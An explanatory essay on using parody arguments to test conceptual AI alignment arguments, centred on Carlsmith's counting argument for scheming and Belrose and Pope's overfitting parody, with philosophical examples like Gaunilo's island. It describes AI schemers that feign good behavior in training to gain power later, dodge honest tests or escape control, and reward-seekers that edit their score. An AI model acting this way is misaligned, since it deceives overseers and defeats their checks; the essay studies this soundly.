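# Parody arguments as tests of conceptual arguments about AI alignment

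## Arguments about AI risk that experiments cannot yet settle

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of this work consists of experiments in which researchers train a model and test its behavior. But some of the field's most important claims concern systems that nobody has built yet, or behavior that a capable system would have reason to hide. A conceptual alignment argument is about how AI systems will behave, and it rests mainly on reasoning because nobody can yet observe whether its conclusion is true. One way to test such an argument is to write a parody of it, which applies the same structure to a subject where the conclusion is obviously false.

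The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge its quality. In the easiest domains, they check whether a number went up, such as a score on a standard test. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the math is right. Conceptual research can't be checked by experiment or formal proof, so people have to judge it by "just thinking about it". Some alignment research is conceptual, but Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity's record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker than in science.

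Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that people may err in a consistent direction when making this kind of judgment. They describe alignment research as full of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They worry that when AI agents do this research, mistakes could go unnoticed even if no agent means any harm. But if they are right about human judgment, a bad argument written by a person could survive in much the same way.

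### How training produces a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. Setting the parameters determines which function the network computes, meaning which output it gives for each possible input. Training is the search for good parameter values.

The search needs a measure of failure, which researchers call the loss. Take the smallest possible case, a formula with a single parameter *w* that turns an input *x* into *w* × *x*, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. Start with *w* = 1. The output is 2, which is off by 4, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, which means that raising *w* will lower the loss. So the procedure moves *w* upward by a small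 fraction of the slope, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Now *w* is 1.8, the output is 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. More steps bring *w* close to 3, where the loss is zero. The general rule is

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this rule to all the parameters at once, and a large model has billions of them. The "gradient" is the slope when there are many parameters, and "stochastic" refers to the small random batch of examples used to estimate it at each step. Some training uses a reward, where higher is better, instead of a loss. Developers of chatbots typically train a network to predict text, then train it further on scores that reflect which answers people prefer. In both stages, the adjustments push the network toward better scores on the training cases.

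A network that matches its training data may still do badly on new data, which is called overfitting. If it does well on new data, it generalizes. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the training data contained 992 of them, about one in every hundred thousand. To find out what the network had learned, the experimenters needed test data, which are problems not used in training.

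The 992 training examples don't rule out an overfitted result. A function that adds correctly everywhere has a training loss of zero, but so does one that adds correctly on those 992 problems and answers 7 to everything else. Similarly, in curve-fitting, infinitely many wiggly curves pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, and nearly all of them are far off beyond the last point.

The network in the addition experiment did generalize, even though the useless function fits its training data just as well. Networks can also overfit. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who changed the loss to reward failure on new examples and got networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other examples. Something about the ordinary training method must therefore favor functions that generalize. A training method's tendency to find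 some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. Much of the dispute over scheming is about what the inductive bias of SGD is, and whether anyone knows enough about it to predict a model's motives.

### Scheming, and why a good test result says little about it

Motives raise the same problem as addition, because more than one motive could explain a model's behavior in training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs might feign good behavior, uses the example of training that rewards a model for getting gold coins. Several models could collect coins equally well but have different motives.

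One model's goal is to collect gold coins, as its developers intended. Another's is to collect shiny round objects. In training those were always coins, but after training the model collects hubcaps. This is an ordinary error of generalization, and it may be dangerous, but it involves no deception. A reward-seeker's goal is the reward itself, and it collects coins to get it. If it could access the program that keeps the score, it might edit the score instead of collecting coins. A schemer has a goal that it can only achieve later. It understands that it is in training, and it collects coins because a model that scores well is more likely to keep its goals and gain some power to act on them.

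Scheming is behaving well in training as a means to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith's definition is a little narrower, since he requires that the model seek power, for itself or for other AIs. On his account, the model must understand its situation, care about what happens after the "episode" (the stretch of time over which training pushes it to score well), and expect that scoring well now will bring more power later. Bowkis and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, whether or not the model behaves well in training. The arguments that follow concern the narrower sense.

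The reward-seeker is the type of model people most often confuse with the schemer, because both try to score well. The two have different incentives in what Carlsmith calls honest tests. If testers truthfully tell a reward-seeker that it will get reward for showing some bad behavior, it has every reason to show it, but a schemer has a reason to decline if it expects to lose its chance at power by revealing itself.

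Carlsmith's rough estimate is that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by the standard methods of the time and aware of its situation, would have about a 25% chance of being a schemer. He says the number comes from his gut. Suppose someone starts from 25% and runs a set of safety tests that a well-meaning model passes 99% of the time and a schemer, which also tries to pass, passes 95% of the time. A pass should lower the probability of scheming from 25% to about 24%, while a failure should raise it to over 60%. These pass rates are invented, but a pass is weak evidence whenever a schemer passes nearly as often as a well-meaning model, and most results will be passes.

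There are ways around this difficulty in principle. Carlsmith notes that it is worst when behavior is all anyone can observe, and he suggests research on tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and on traps, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Experiments cannot yet settle the conclusion, but this does not show that it is untestable.

The way companies now argue for the safety of their own models shows how far experiments are from settling these arguments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims that severe and pervasive misalignment of which it is unaware is very unlikely. It supports the claim partly with its alignment tests and partly with its experience of earlier models and of how training tends to go. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests as tests more often than it believes.

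In October, three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, reviewed Anthropic's case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their own review relatively lightweight.

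Limited capability is reassuring, but less so as models improve, and it does not show what goals a more capable model would have. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published the month before METR's review, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Without settled methods, people will keep using theoretical arguments, good or bad. Carlsmith considers such arguments "somewhat useful" while data are scarce, and calls for as much empirical evidence as possible.

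### Counting possibilities and weighing them

Many of these arguments depend on how many possibilities there are of one kind or another, and it is easy to mistake "more possibilities" for "more likely". Suppose a restaurant's menu has nine dishes with meat and three without, and last year's receipts show that one of the meatless dishes, a cheap and famous lentil soup, accounts for half of all orders. The chance that the next customer orders a meatless dish is then at least 50%, not the 25% we would get by counting dishes, and the number of meat dishes has very little bearing on it.

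A probability distribution assigns each dish a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A measure is a more general rule that assigns a weight to each set of possibilities, whether or not the weights add up to one. Counting is the special case in which every possibility has the same weight. Belrose and Pope point out that counting works for dice because people make dice so that each side comes up equally often. That reason doesn't apply to the menu, since nobody designed it so that every dish would sell equally well.

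The possible networks and goals may also be infinite. Infinitely many curves through ten points behave sensibly beyond them, and infinitely many do not, so saying that there are "more" bad curves has no definite meaning without a measure. Carlsmith is aware of this, and writes of the comparative number "and/or" measure of goals that lead to scheming. He also warns that such arguments can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training selects among goals. In the restaurant example, selection depends on customers' tastes, while in training it depends on SGD, the data and the design of the network. Counting the possible results does not show which ones training is likely to produce.

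### A check that stops short of the conclusion

When nobody can observe an argument's conclusion, researchers can still examine the steps that lead to it. This can expose a bad argument, but it can't show whether the conclusion is true, because people often reach true conclusions by bad reasoning. For example, a student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. But cancelling the sixes in 26/63 gives 2/3, which is incorrect, so the method is invalid.

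A parody argument tests an argument by applying the same reasoning to a case where the answer is known. Suppose a cook says that a soufflé can fail in a hundred ways and succeed in only one, so tonight's will probably fail. A guest replies that a plane can come down in countless places off the runway and only one place on it, so the next flight will probably miss the runway. Planes nearly always land where they should, so counting the ways to fail cannot be enough to show that failure is likely. The cook might answer that a trained pilot is steering the plane, while nobody in the kitchen has ever made a soufflé. That difference is relevant, but it is a new argument about skill and no longer relies on the count. Belrose and Pope used a parody of this kind against Carlsmith, with overfitting networks as the comparison. Whether their parody succeeds depends on whether the two cases really are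 alike, and even a complete success would leave open whether AI systems will scheme.

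## What a parody argument is and what it can prove

The dinner guest's comparison of a soufflé with a landing plane was a one-sentence parody. A careful parody takes four steps, which are easiest to follow with an argument that takes no expertise to judge. Suppose someone says that some nurses are runners and some runners are vegetarians, so some nurses are vegetarians. The conclusion is surely true, and the reasoning seems plausible.

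First, extract the form of the argument. Replace the subject matter with letters and keep only the words that carry the reasoning:

Some A are B, some B are C, so some A are C.

The second step is to replace the letters with words, using the same word for the same letter throughout. With cats for A, animals for B and dogs for C, the argument becomes "some cats are animals, some animals are dogs, so some cats are dogs". The third step is to check that the new premises are true. They are, because "some" in logic just means "at least one". The last step is to check that the new conclusion is false, which it is, because no cat is a dog.

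An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are all true, and a form is valid if every argument that fits it is valid. A single argument with true premises and a false conclusion is therefore enough to prove that its form is invalid. The argument about cats, animals and dogs proves this of the form above. The original argument fails because the runners who are nurses may be different people from the runners who are vegetarians. Plenty of nurses may still be vegetarians, but this argument gives no reason to think so.

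A parody shows that an argument's form is invalid only if the parody's premises are true and its conclusion is false. "Some cats are birds, some birds are penguins, so some cats are penguins" has a false conclusion, but it also has a false premise, and even a valid argument can have a false conclusion if a premise is false. "Some cats are pets, some pets are black, so some cats are black" has true premises, but its conclusion is also true, so we learn nothing about whether the form is valid.

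Philosophers use the same test on each other. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe 2008, in *Argumentation*) quotes Ted Sider's reconstruction of Richard Swinburne's argument for the soul: necessarily, if I go on existing without any of my earlier physical stuff, I have a soul; possibly, I do go on existing in that way; so I have a soul. Sider's parody is that necessarily, if Bill Clinton is a bachelor, he is unmarried; possibly, Bill Clinton is a bachelor; so Bill Clinton is unmarried. The premises are true, since Clinton might never have married, but the conclusion is false because he did marry.

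Most real cases are less clear-cut. Juthe imagines someone arguing that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about what they are. An opponent replies that people also disagree about the exact height of mountains, but nobody concludes that mountains have no height. Juthe expects the answer that independent observers can measure a mountain but not a moral principle. That may well be a relevant difference, meaning a feature that explains why one argument could fail while the other holds. But the original argument relied only on disagreement, so anyone who brings in measurement to save it has added a premise and has to defend that premise too.

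According to Juthe, such a refutation is stronger the more clearly the arguments are parallel, the parody's premises are true and its conclusion is false. The cats and dogs example clearly meets all three conditions, while the dispute over the mountains example is about whether the arguments are parallel.

### Counterexamples, reductios, analogies and "proving too much"

People often confuse parodies with other ways of attacking an argument, and one remark can sometimes serve as both a parody and a counterexample. In 2006 a Swedish local newspaper opposed a plan to let the state monitor more of what people do online. It asked those who thought only criminals need privacy why most of us lock the toilet door. Juthe points out that this could be a parody of their argument, in which you shouldn't mind being watched in the toilet because you have nothing to hide there. A supporter of the plan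 can then object that toilets and the internet are different. But the remark could also be a counterexample to the general premise that whoever has nothing to hide should not mind being watched. The supporter would then have to withdraw or rewrite that premise. Juthe recommends the counterexample against opponents who will dismiss any comparison, but adds that it only works if the opponent's argument relied on the general premise. Otherwise the critic has attacked a straw man.

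A *reductio ad absurdum*, or reductio, shows that a claim is false by assuming it and deriving a contradiction. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding one to it would give a larger one, so there is no largest whole number. A parody applies the target's reasoning to a different subject, without assuming the target's conclusion. It refutes the reasoning but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

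An ordinary analogy compares two things to learn about one of them, whereas a parody compares two arguments. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* contains both. Cleanthes uses an ordinary analogy when he argues that the world resembles a machine in its intricate parts, and since machines come from designers, the world probably does too. Philo, the sceptic, replies with a parody. He argues that the world also resembles a plant, and since plants grow from seeds, the world probably grew from a seed. He wants to show that neither comparison is convincing, because the two are about equally strong and lead to different conclusions, and he isn't proposing a theory about seeds. Juthe calls a parody a "meta-argument" because it is an argument about arguments.

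The complaint that an argument "proves too much" is looser than any of these. It means that if the reasoning were good, it would also establish something false. You can make this complaint without working out the details, which a parody supplies. Harry Gensler argued that if you are consistent and think abortion is normally permissible, you will consent to the idea of your mother having aborted you. You don't consent to it, so you can't consistently think abortion is normally permissible. Bryan Wilson kept every step but replaced abortion with contraception, which led to the conclusion that you can't consistently approve of contraception either. Juthe thinks most people would reject this conclusion. But some people believe contraception is wrong, and they can consistently accept both arguments. The parody shows them only that Gensler's reasoning also applies to contraception.

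### Anselm's God and Gaunilo's island

The most famous parody in philosophy is Gaunilo's reply to Anselm of Canterbury. In the *Proslogion* of 1078, Anselm tried to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. This is an ontological argument, an attempt to prove God's existence by reason without observing the world. Anselm addressed it to the "fool" of the Psalms who says there is no God, and Gaunilo, a contemporary, replied on the fool's behalf in *Pro Insipiente*. Gaunilo describes a lost island somewhere in the ocean, richer than the Islands of the Blest and better than any inhabited country. He suggests that if Anselm's reasoning were good, one could use it to prove that the island exists.

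The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* lays out both arguments in the same seven steps, with a somewhat more precise description of the island. In the table, G is "that than which no greater can be conceived" and I is "that island than which no greater island can be conceived".

| Step | Anselm's argument | The island parody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fool understands the description of G. | The fool understands the description of I. |
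| 2 | Whatever someone understands exists in the understanding. | The same. |
| 3 | So G exists in the understanding. | So I exists in the understanding. |
| 4 | If so, one can conceive of G existing in reality. | If so, one can conceive of I existing in reality. |
| 5 | G is greater if it is real than if it is in the understanding alone. | I is greater if it is real than if it is in the understanding alone. |
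| 6 | Nobody can conceive of anything greater than G. | Nobody can conceive of an island greater than I. |
| 7 | So G exists in reality. | So I exists in reality. |

Steps 3 to 6 are meant to be a reductio. Suppose that G exists only in the understanding. We can conceive of G as real (step 4), and it would then be greater than it is (step 5). We would then be conceiving of something greater than G, which step 6 rules out. So G must be real. The same reasoning, word for word, leads to the conclusion that the island is real.

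According to the encyclopedia, it is not quite clear how step 7 follows from the earlier steps, but a critic who uses the parody doesn't have to settle that. The two arguments have the same form, so either both are valid or both are invalid. If they are invalid, Anselm's argument fails. If they are valid, one of the island's premises must be false, because there is no such island. Anselm's defenders therefore need a premise that an atheist or agnostic should accept about G while rejecting its counterpart about the island. The encyclopedia compares each premise with its counterpart and finds no such premise.

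The University of Notre Dame's *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* presents the reply as a short argument. If Anselm's argument is any good, there is an equally good argument that the greatest conceivable island exists. There is no sound proof of such an island (a sound argument is a valid one with true premises). So Anselm's proof isn't sound either. This reasoning is valid, and hardly anyone doubts the second premise. Nearly all the disagreement is over the first premise, that the two arguments are equally good.

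### Nagasawa's two ways for a parody to fail

In *The Ontological Argument and the Devil* (2010), the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa argues that every parody of the ontological argument, including those nobody has written yet, is either not structurally parallel to its target or not dialectically parallel to it. Two arguments are structurally parallel if they take the same steps. On the natural reading, they are dialectically parallel if the people they are meant to persuade have as much reason to accept the premises of one as those of the other.

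Gaunilo's own wording illustrates the structural failure. He describes his island as better than every inhabited country, which is a weaker claim than being the greatest island anyone could conceive of. Assuming that this island exists only in the understanding therefore leads to no contradiction. It would be greater if it were real, but the description never ruled out a greater island. Gaunilo's version fails at step 6, where Anselm's does not. The encyclopedia's version fixes this by changing the description.

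Even with its structure repaired, the island parody faces a dialectical objection from Alvin Plantinga. He says that any island could be improved by adding palm trees, so the phrase "island than which no greater island can be conceived" makes no sense. Knowledge, by contrast, has a maximum, which is knowing everything. If Plantinga is right, an atheist could reasonably accept the first step of Anselm's argument but reject the first step of the parody.

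The encyclopedia gives several answers to the objection that more palm trees could always make an island greater. At some point, more palm trees only make the island crowded. A great island needs a balance of many good things, and nobody knows that there is no best balance. The encyclopedia also offers a parody that avoids the objection, about the greatest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum score. Even if nobody had sat the test yet, the same seven steps would show that someone had already got full marks.

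Finally, Nagasawa claims that a parody which avoids both failures becomes the ontological argument itself. AntiGod, a parody by Peter Millican, illustrates this. Nagasawa (2012), in *Is There a Shallow Logical Refutation of the Ontological Argument?*, describes AntiGod as almost identical to God, but "most effectively evil" instead of morally perfect. He finds the parody interesting because it seems to need no metaphysical assumptions. But for Anselm, greatness includes whatever it is better to be than not to be, so an evil being can't be the greatest conceivable one, and the parody's premises are less acceptable than Anselm's. A critic could repair the parody by making the being good, but a supremely powerful, wise and good being is God.

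That is a fair complaint about AntiGod, but it doesn't apply to the test score, which has no moral character. It is also hard to see how anyone could show in advance that every parody must fail. Since every parody differs from its target in some way, a defender of the target has to find a difference that explains why the target could succeed where the parody fails.

Millican himself has not answered on AntiGod's behalf in his latest reply. Millican (2023), in *Nagasawa's Maximal God and the Ontological Argument*, defends a different objection to Anselm, which concerns an ambiguity, and saves his parody for a more modern argument. This is Plantinga's version, which uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Plantinga defines a maximally great being as one that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good in every possible world. His only premise is that such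 a being is possible. If it is possible, it exists in at least one world. By definition it then has those qualities in every world, and our own world is one of them. (This uses a system of logic called S5, in which all possible worlds agree about what is necessary.)

Millican replies with a parody in which an "omnibunnyquin" is something that, in every possible world, is a rabbit with naturally red and yellow patches. If an omnibunnyquin is possible, then by the same steps as in Plantinga's argument, a red and yellow rabbit exists in our world. The two arguments have exactly the same structure, because Plantinga's logic doesn't depend on power, knowledge or goodness. A defender will say that rabbits are not the kind of thing that could exist in every possible world. Millican agrees, and says most philosophers would. But atheists think the same about gods, and he argues that nothing in Nagasawa's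 defence of the argument gives them a reason to change their minds.

The rabbit parody shows how much Plantinga's premise assumes, though it doesn't prove the premise false. We usually grant that something is possible out of open-mindedness, but granting it here commits us to the whole conclusion.

An even closer comparison in the encyclopedia replaces "possibly, God exists" with "possibly, God does not exist" and keeps everything else, so the conclusion becomes that God necessarily does not exist. This is not strictly a parody, because nobody has shown that its conclusion is false. But the two arguments can't both be sound, and undecided people have no reason to prefer either premise without further argument.

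### Knowing that an argument fails without knowing where

Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure that ontological arguments are no good than to say precisely what is wrong with them. A parody often leaves its readers in this position. The island parody shows that something in Anselm's seven steps is unreliable. It doesn't show whether the fault is in treating existence as a quality that makes things greater, as many followers of Immanuel Kant believe, in the idea that things can exist "in the understanding", or somewhere else.

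Millican's objection about ambiguity explains where the argument goes wrong, which a parody doesn't do. The words "that than which no greater can be conceived" might pick out whatever is in fact the greatest. For an atheist, Millican suggests, this might be somebody like the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, who certainly existed but wasn't God. Or the words might pick out whatever would be the greatest if it were real. That is God, but there is then no contradiction in saying that God isn't real, because the idea of God just lacks the greatness it would have had. The argument looks convincing only while the reader switches from one meaning to the other. The same ambiguity arises with islands, since the greatest island there is obviously exists, but the greatest there could be may not.

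If Millican is right, his diagnosis is more useful than the parody, because it also shows which repairs to Anselm's argument will fail. The encyclopedia similarly says that critics should show that an argument is invalid or that a premise is false if they can, in which case a parody has at most academic interest. It adds that a parody is most useful when the argument is too vague for anyone to locate the mistake. Each parody is also written against one formulation of its target, so if a defender rewords a premise, the critic has to check whether the parody still fits.

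Even careful writers can misjudge what a parody has exposed. Juthe discusses an argument that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated but did not endorse. Its first premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what will make me happiest in the long run, and that it is also always what morality requires. But without a moral government of the universe, what makes me happiest would sometimes differ from what morality requires. So there is such a government, a god or something like one. J. L. Mackie answered with a story about a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. The army must not be wiped out, and it must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies. The general concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

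The general is clearly a fool. His reasoning is also invalid, since the things we must not allow may happen anyway. Sidgwick's stated premises, however, do entail Sidgwick's conclusion. Juthe infers that two arguments can be parallel without sharing a logical form, and that Sidgwick's argument must contain a hidden false premise which makes it invalid. The second inference can't be right, because if the stated premises entail the conclusion, no unstated premise can change that. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject one of the three stated premises.

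The story of the general does show that nobody could be sure of Sidgwick's first two premises without already knowing whether the universe has a moral government. In Mackie's view, what it is rational to do depends on the facts, so our feelings about what is rational can't be evidence of what the facts are. Someone who doesn't yet know whether there is a moral government therefore can't insist that pursuing happiness and acting morally always require the same action. In Nagasawa's terms, the parallel is dialectical rather than structural, and it gives no evidence that the logical form of Sidgwick's argument is faulty.

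### Valid arguments that fit an invalid form

An argument can fit an invalid form and still be valid. For example, "some cats are pets, some pets are black cats, so some cats are black cats" fits the form "some A are B, some B are C, so some A are C", which the dog example showed to be invalid. This argument is valid because if some pets are black cats, then at least one cat is a black cat.

The argument about black cats is valid because it also has a more detailed form, in which C is "both D and A": some A are B, some B are both D and A, so some A are both D and A. No argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion. The parody about dogs leaves out the repetition of A that makes the argument valid, so a critic who used it against the argument about black cats would be wrongly rejecting a valid argument.

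The philosopher Gerald Massey made this point in "The Fallacy behind Fallacies". As García Duque (2011) recounts, Massey took the textbook fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers P from "if P then Q" and Q, and gave a valid example of it. Such examples are easy to build: "If Ann came, then Ann and Bob both came. Ann and Bob both came. So Ann came." This argument is valid despite its form because the second premise alone entails the conclusion.

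Massey concluded that invalidity is harder to prove than validity. To prove an argument valid, it's enough to find one valid form that it fits. Finding an invalid form proves much less, because every argument fits one. Any argument with two premises, even a valid one, has the form "P, Q, so R", which is invalid. To refute its target, a parody must keep every feature that might be making the target valid, and a critic can overlook one.

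Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, regards "refutation by analogy" as insecure, partly because an argument's form is hard to determine. Others are less worried. Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, holds that people can justify judgments of both validity and invalidity to varying degrees. Botting, in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, concedes that "this argument has an invalid form, so it is invalid" is not itself valid, but thinks it can still be a good argument.

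Botting's view fits how such disputes go in practice. Once a critic has offered a parody, the defender of the original argument can try to name a feature that it left out. If there is one, the critic can write a new parody that includes it. The defender of the nurse argument has no such feature to name. In the black cat case, the new parody will never succeed, because no parody that repeats A has true premises and a false conclusion.

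We can also test the nurse argument without considering its form. There could be a town where every nurse eats meat, some nurses run, and the only vegetarians are a few teachers in the running club. In that town, some nurses are runners and some runners are vegetarians, but no nurse is a vegetarian. The argument's premises can therefore be true when its conclusion is false, so it is invalid. The example doesn't refute someone who said only that some nurses are *probably* vegetarians, since that person already accepts that such towns are possible.

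## The counting argument for scheming and its overfitting parallel

Carlsmith's counting argument is about what training will probably produce, so one imagined exception can't refute it. A critic needs a case where the same reasoning made an outcome look very likely, but it didn't happen. Belrose and Pope think neural networks are such a case, because the same reasoning implies that they should nearly always overfit, and they don't.

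### What Carlsmith assumes about the model

The argument covers only some AI systems. Carlsmith assumes that the model is goal-directed, by which he means that it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, based on a picture of how the world works. He says this assumption isn't innocuous, but he wants to separate whether AI systems will have goals from which goals they will have. He also assumes that the model understands its situation, including that it is in training and what the training rewards. He expects at least some advanced systems to understand this by default, since it helps with real-world tasks and a system connected to the internet can easily learn the facts. Finally, he assumes that developers use methods much like those of 2023, without tools good enough to catch scheming by inspecting a network's internals.

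Even a model like this will scheme only if it expects to benefit. On the best-known account, it benefits because it keeps its goals and later gets the power to act on them. Carlsmith has doubts about both claims. Training keeps adjusting the network while the model schemes, and its goals may change as a result. He imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him better at stacking. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least prefer different charities. The goals would also have to last until some model could escape or take over, and that might be a later model than the one that first had them. The counting argument depends on this account, or some other account of why scheming benefits a model, being right.

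### From counting goals to expecting schemers

In the gold coin example, a model that scores well without scheming needs a goal closely tied to the coins or to the reward. A schemer's goal can be almost anything that reaches beyond the episode, such as Carlsmith's examples of paperclips, staples and happiness over all time. With any of these goals, it will collect coins for now. The strict counting argument is that there are therefore "more" schemers that score well than non-schemers that do, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

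The counting argument improves on a cruder one, that a model will probably have bad goals because few possible goals are good. Carlsmith compares the cruder argument to saying that nobody will ever build a car because nearly every arrangement of car parts is not a car. People who train models don't pick goals at random, just as people who build cars don't arrange the parts at random. The counting argument accounts for this by excluding every model that scores badly. Its claim is that most of the remaining models are schemers.

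Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because he can't see how to justify its last step. That step would be justified if SGD were equally likely to find any high-scoring model, but schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect what SGD finds. A schemer has to work out that scoring well will serve its goal and has to keep looking for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning might lower its score.

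Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show that if training favors non-schemers even modestly, a hugely lopsided count of goals could make no difference. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals (about a million trillion trillion) for every goal of another kind, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and a friend told Carlsmith that training a very large model might take more than a million steps.

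Carlsmith gives most weight to the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score well, provided that scheming helps it achieve its goals. So unless there is a further reason why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters here. A model could also behave well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility substantial weight, because it requires one peculiar goal, whereas many different goals could lead to scheming.

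He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like a way to split it into parts that people could examine separately. He also wonders whether he finds it persuasive mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously. These doubts matter because something like this argument accounts for a substantial portion of his credence in scheming, and he thinks some version of it underlies most of the other arguments for scheming that he knows of.

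He sums up his report by asking a question: if models will have goals and understand their situation, if many goals lead to scheming, and if schemers score nearly as well as anything can, on what grounds would anyone assume that training has produced a non-schemer? This puts the burden of proof on people who expect a non-schemer, and Belrose and Pope don't accept that burden.

### The same steps with overfitting as the conclusion

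*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* came out in February 2024, three months after Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith had read a draft and said he found the hazy version of the counting argument more compelling, so the paper parodies both versions.

| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 1 | To score well, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. | To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function. |
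| Strict 2 | A schemer can have a very wide range of goals and still score well. | An overfitted network can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. |
| Strict 3 | So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. | So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize. |
| Strict 4 | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits. |
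| Hazy 1 | There seem to be "lots of ways" to be a schemer and score well, if scheming pays. | There seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit massively and score well in training. |
| Hazy 2 | So without a further reason why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. | So without a further reason why training won't select an overfitted network, the possibility deserves substantial weight. |

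People really believed the argument in the right-hand column. According to Belrose and Pope, before deep learning it was common to assume that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. They cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which uses wiggly curves to illustrate the danger. Overfitting is a better test than an invented example because counting has already misled people who knew the subject well.

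They also claim that the parody's premises are better supported than Carlsmith's. They don't say exactly why, but there are at least two good reasons. First, the parody's second step doesn't need a condition like Carlsmith's that scheming is advantageous. Second, we can work out exactly how many functions fit the training data for a simple task, but nobody has a list of the goals an AI system could have, or an agreed way to count them. If the inference fails even from premises that are hard to doubt, Carlsmith can't defend it by arguing that his own premises are good. In Nagasawa's terms, anyone who accepts the premises about scheming has at least as much reason to accept the premises about overfitting.

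Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are generally unsound in this domain. After discussing other arguments for scheming, they put the probability that it will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% is 250 times as high, but his estimate is for a model that already has goals and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope set no such condition, and they argue that AI systems are unlikely to have a distinct inner goal that drives the rest of their behavior.

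The parody can't produce a number like 0.1%. If it succeeds completely, it removes one reason to expect scheming, and the probability then depends on the other evidence. For that evidence, Belrose and Pope rely on their views about inductive bias, which they state only briefly. They say, for example, that networks tend toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith's report also contains arguments about the path training takes. In one, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal that does well enough in training, and the goal starts to motivate scheming once the model understands its situation. That argument doesn't require schemers to outnumber other models, though it is more plausible if many goals lead to scheming.

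### How many functions fit 992 sums

The claim that bad functions far outnumber good ones is easiest to check for the network that learned to add. It has 100 million possible pairs of inputs, and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one answer to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Belrose and Pope calculate that writing down just one of these functions would take roughly 179 megabytes.

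The training data fix 992 of the answers. On the other *n* = 99,999,008 questions, a function can give any answer and still fit the training data perfectly. The total number of sheets has about 430 million digits, and the number of sheets that fit has only about 4,300 fewer digits.

Now suppose that training picks one of the remaining sheets uniformly at random. Each unseen question then gets an independent random answer, which is correct with probability *p* = 1/19,999. The average sheet gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen questions right. What is the chance that a sheet gets more than half of them right?

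A tiny exam shows how to find out. Suppose there were only four unseen questions and we wanted at least two correct answers. There are six ways to choose two questions out of four, and any particular two are both correct with probability *p*². The chance that at least one of these pairs is correct can't be more than the sum of the six probabilities, 6*p*², which is about one in 67 million. (The true chance is slightly lower, because the sum counts a sheet with three correct answers several times.)

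With *n* questions, a sheet that gets at least half of them right must contain some set of *n*/2 questions with only correct answers. Any particular set of that size is all correct with probability *p*^(*n*/2). There are fewer than 2^*n* such sets, because each question is either in a set or out of it. Multiplying the two gives

chance of at least half correct ≤ 2^*n* × *p*^(*n*/2) = (4*p*)^(*n*/2).

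Here 4*p* is about 1/5,000 and *n*/2 is about 50 million, so the chance is at most about 10^(−185,000,000). Belrose and Pope report that standard high-precision software couldn't compute the exact proportion. Even on only 1,000 new problems, the random sheet's chance of getting at least half right would be below 10^(−1,848).

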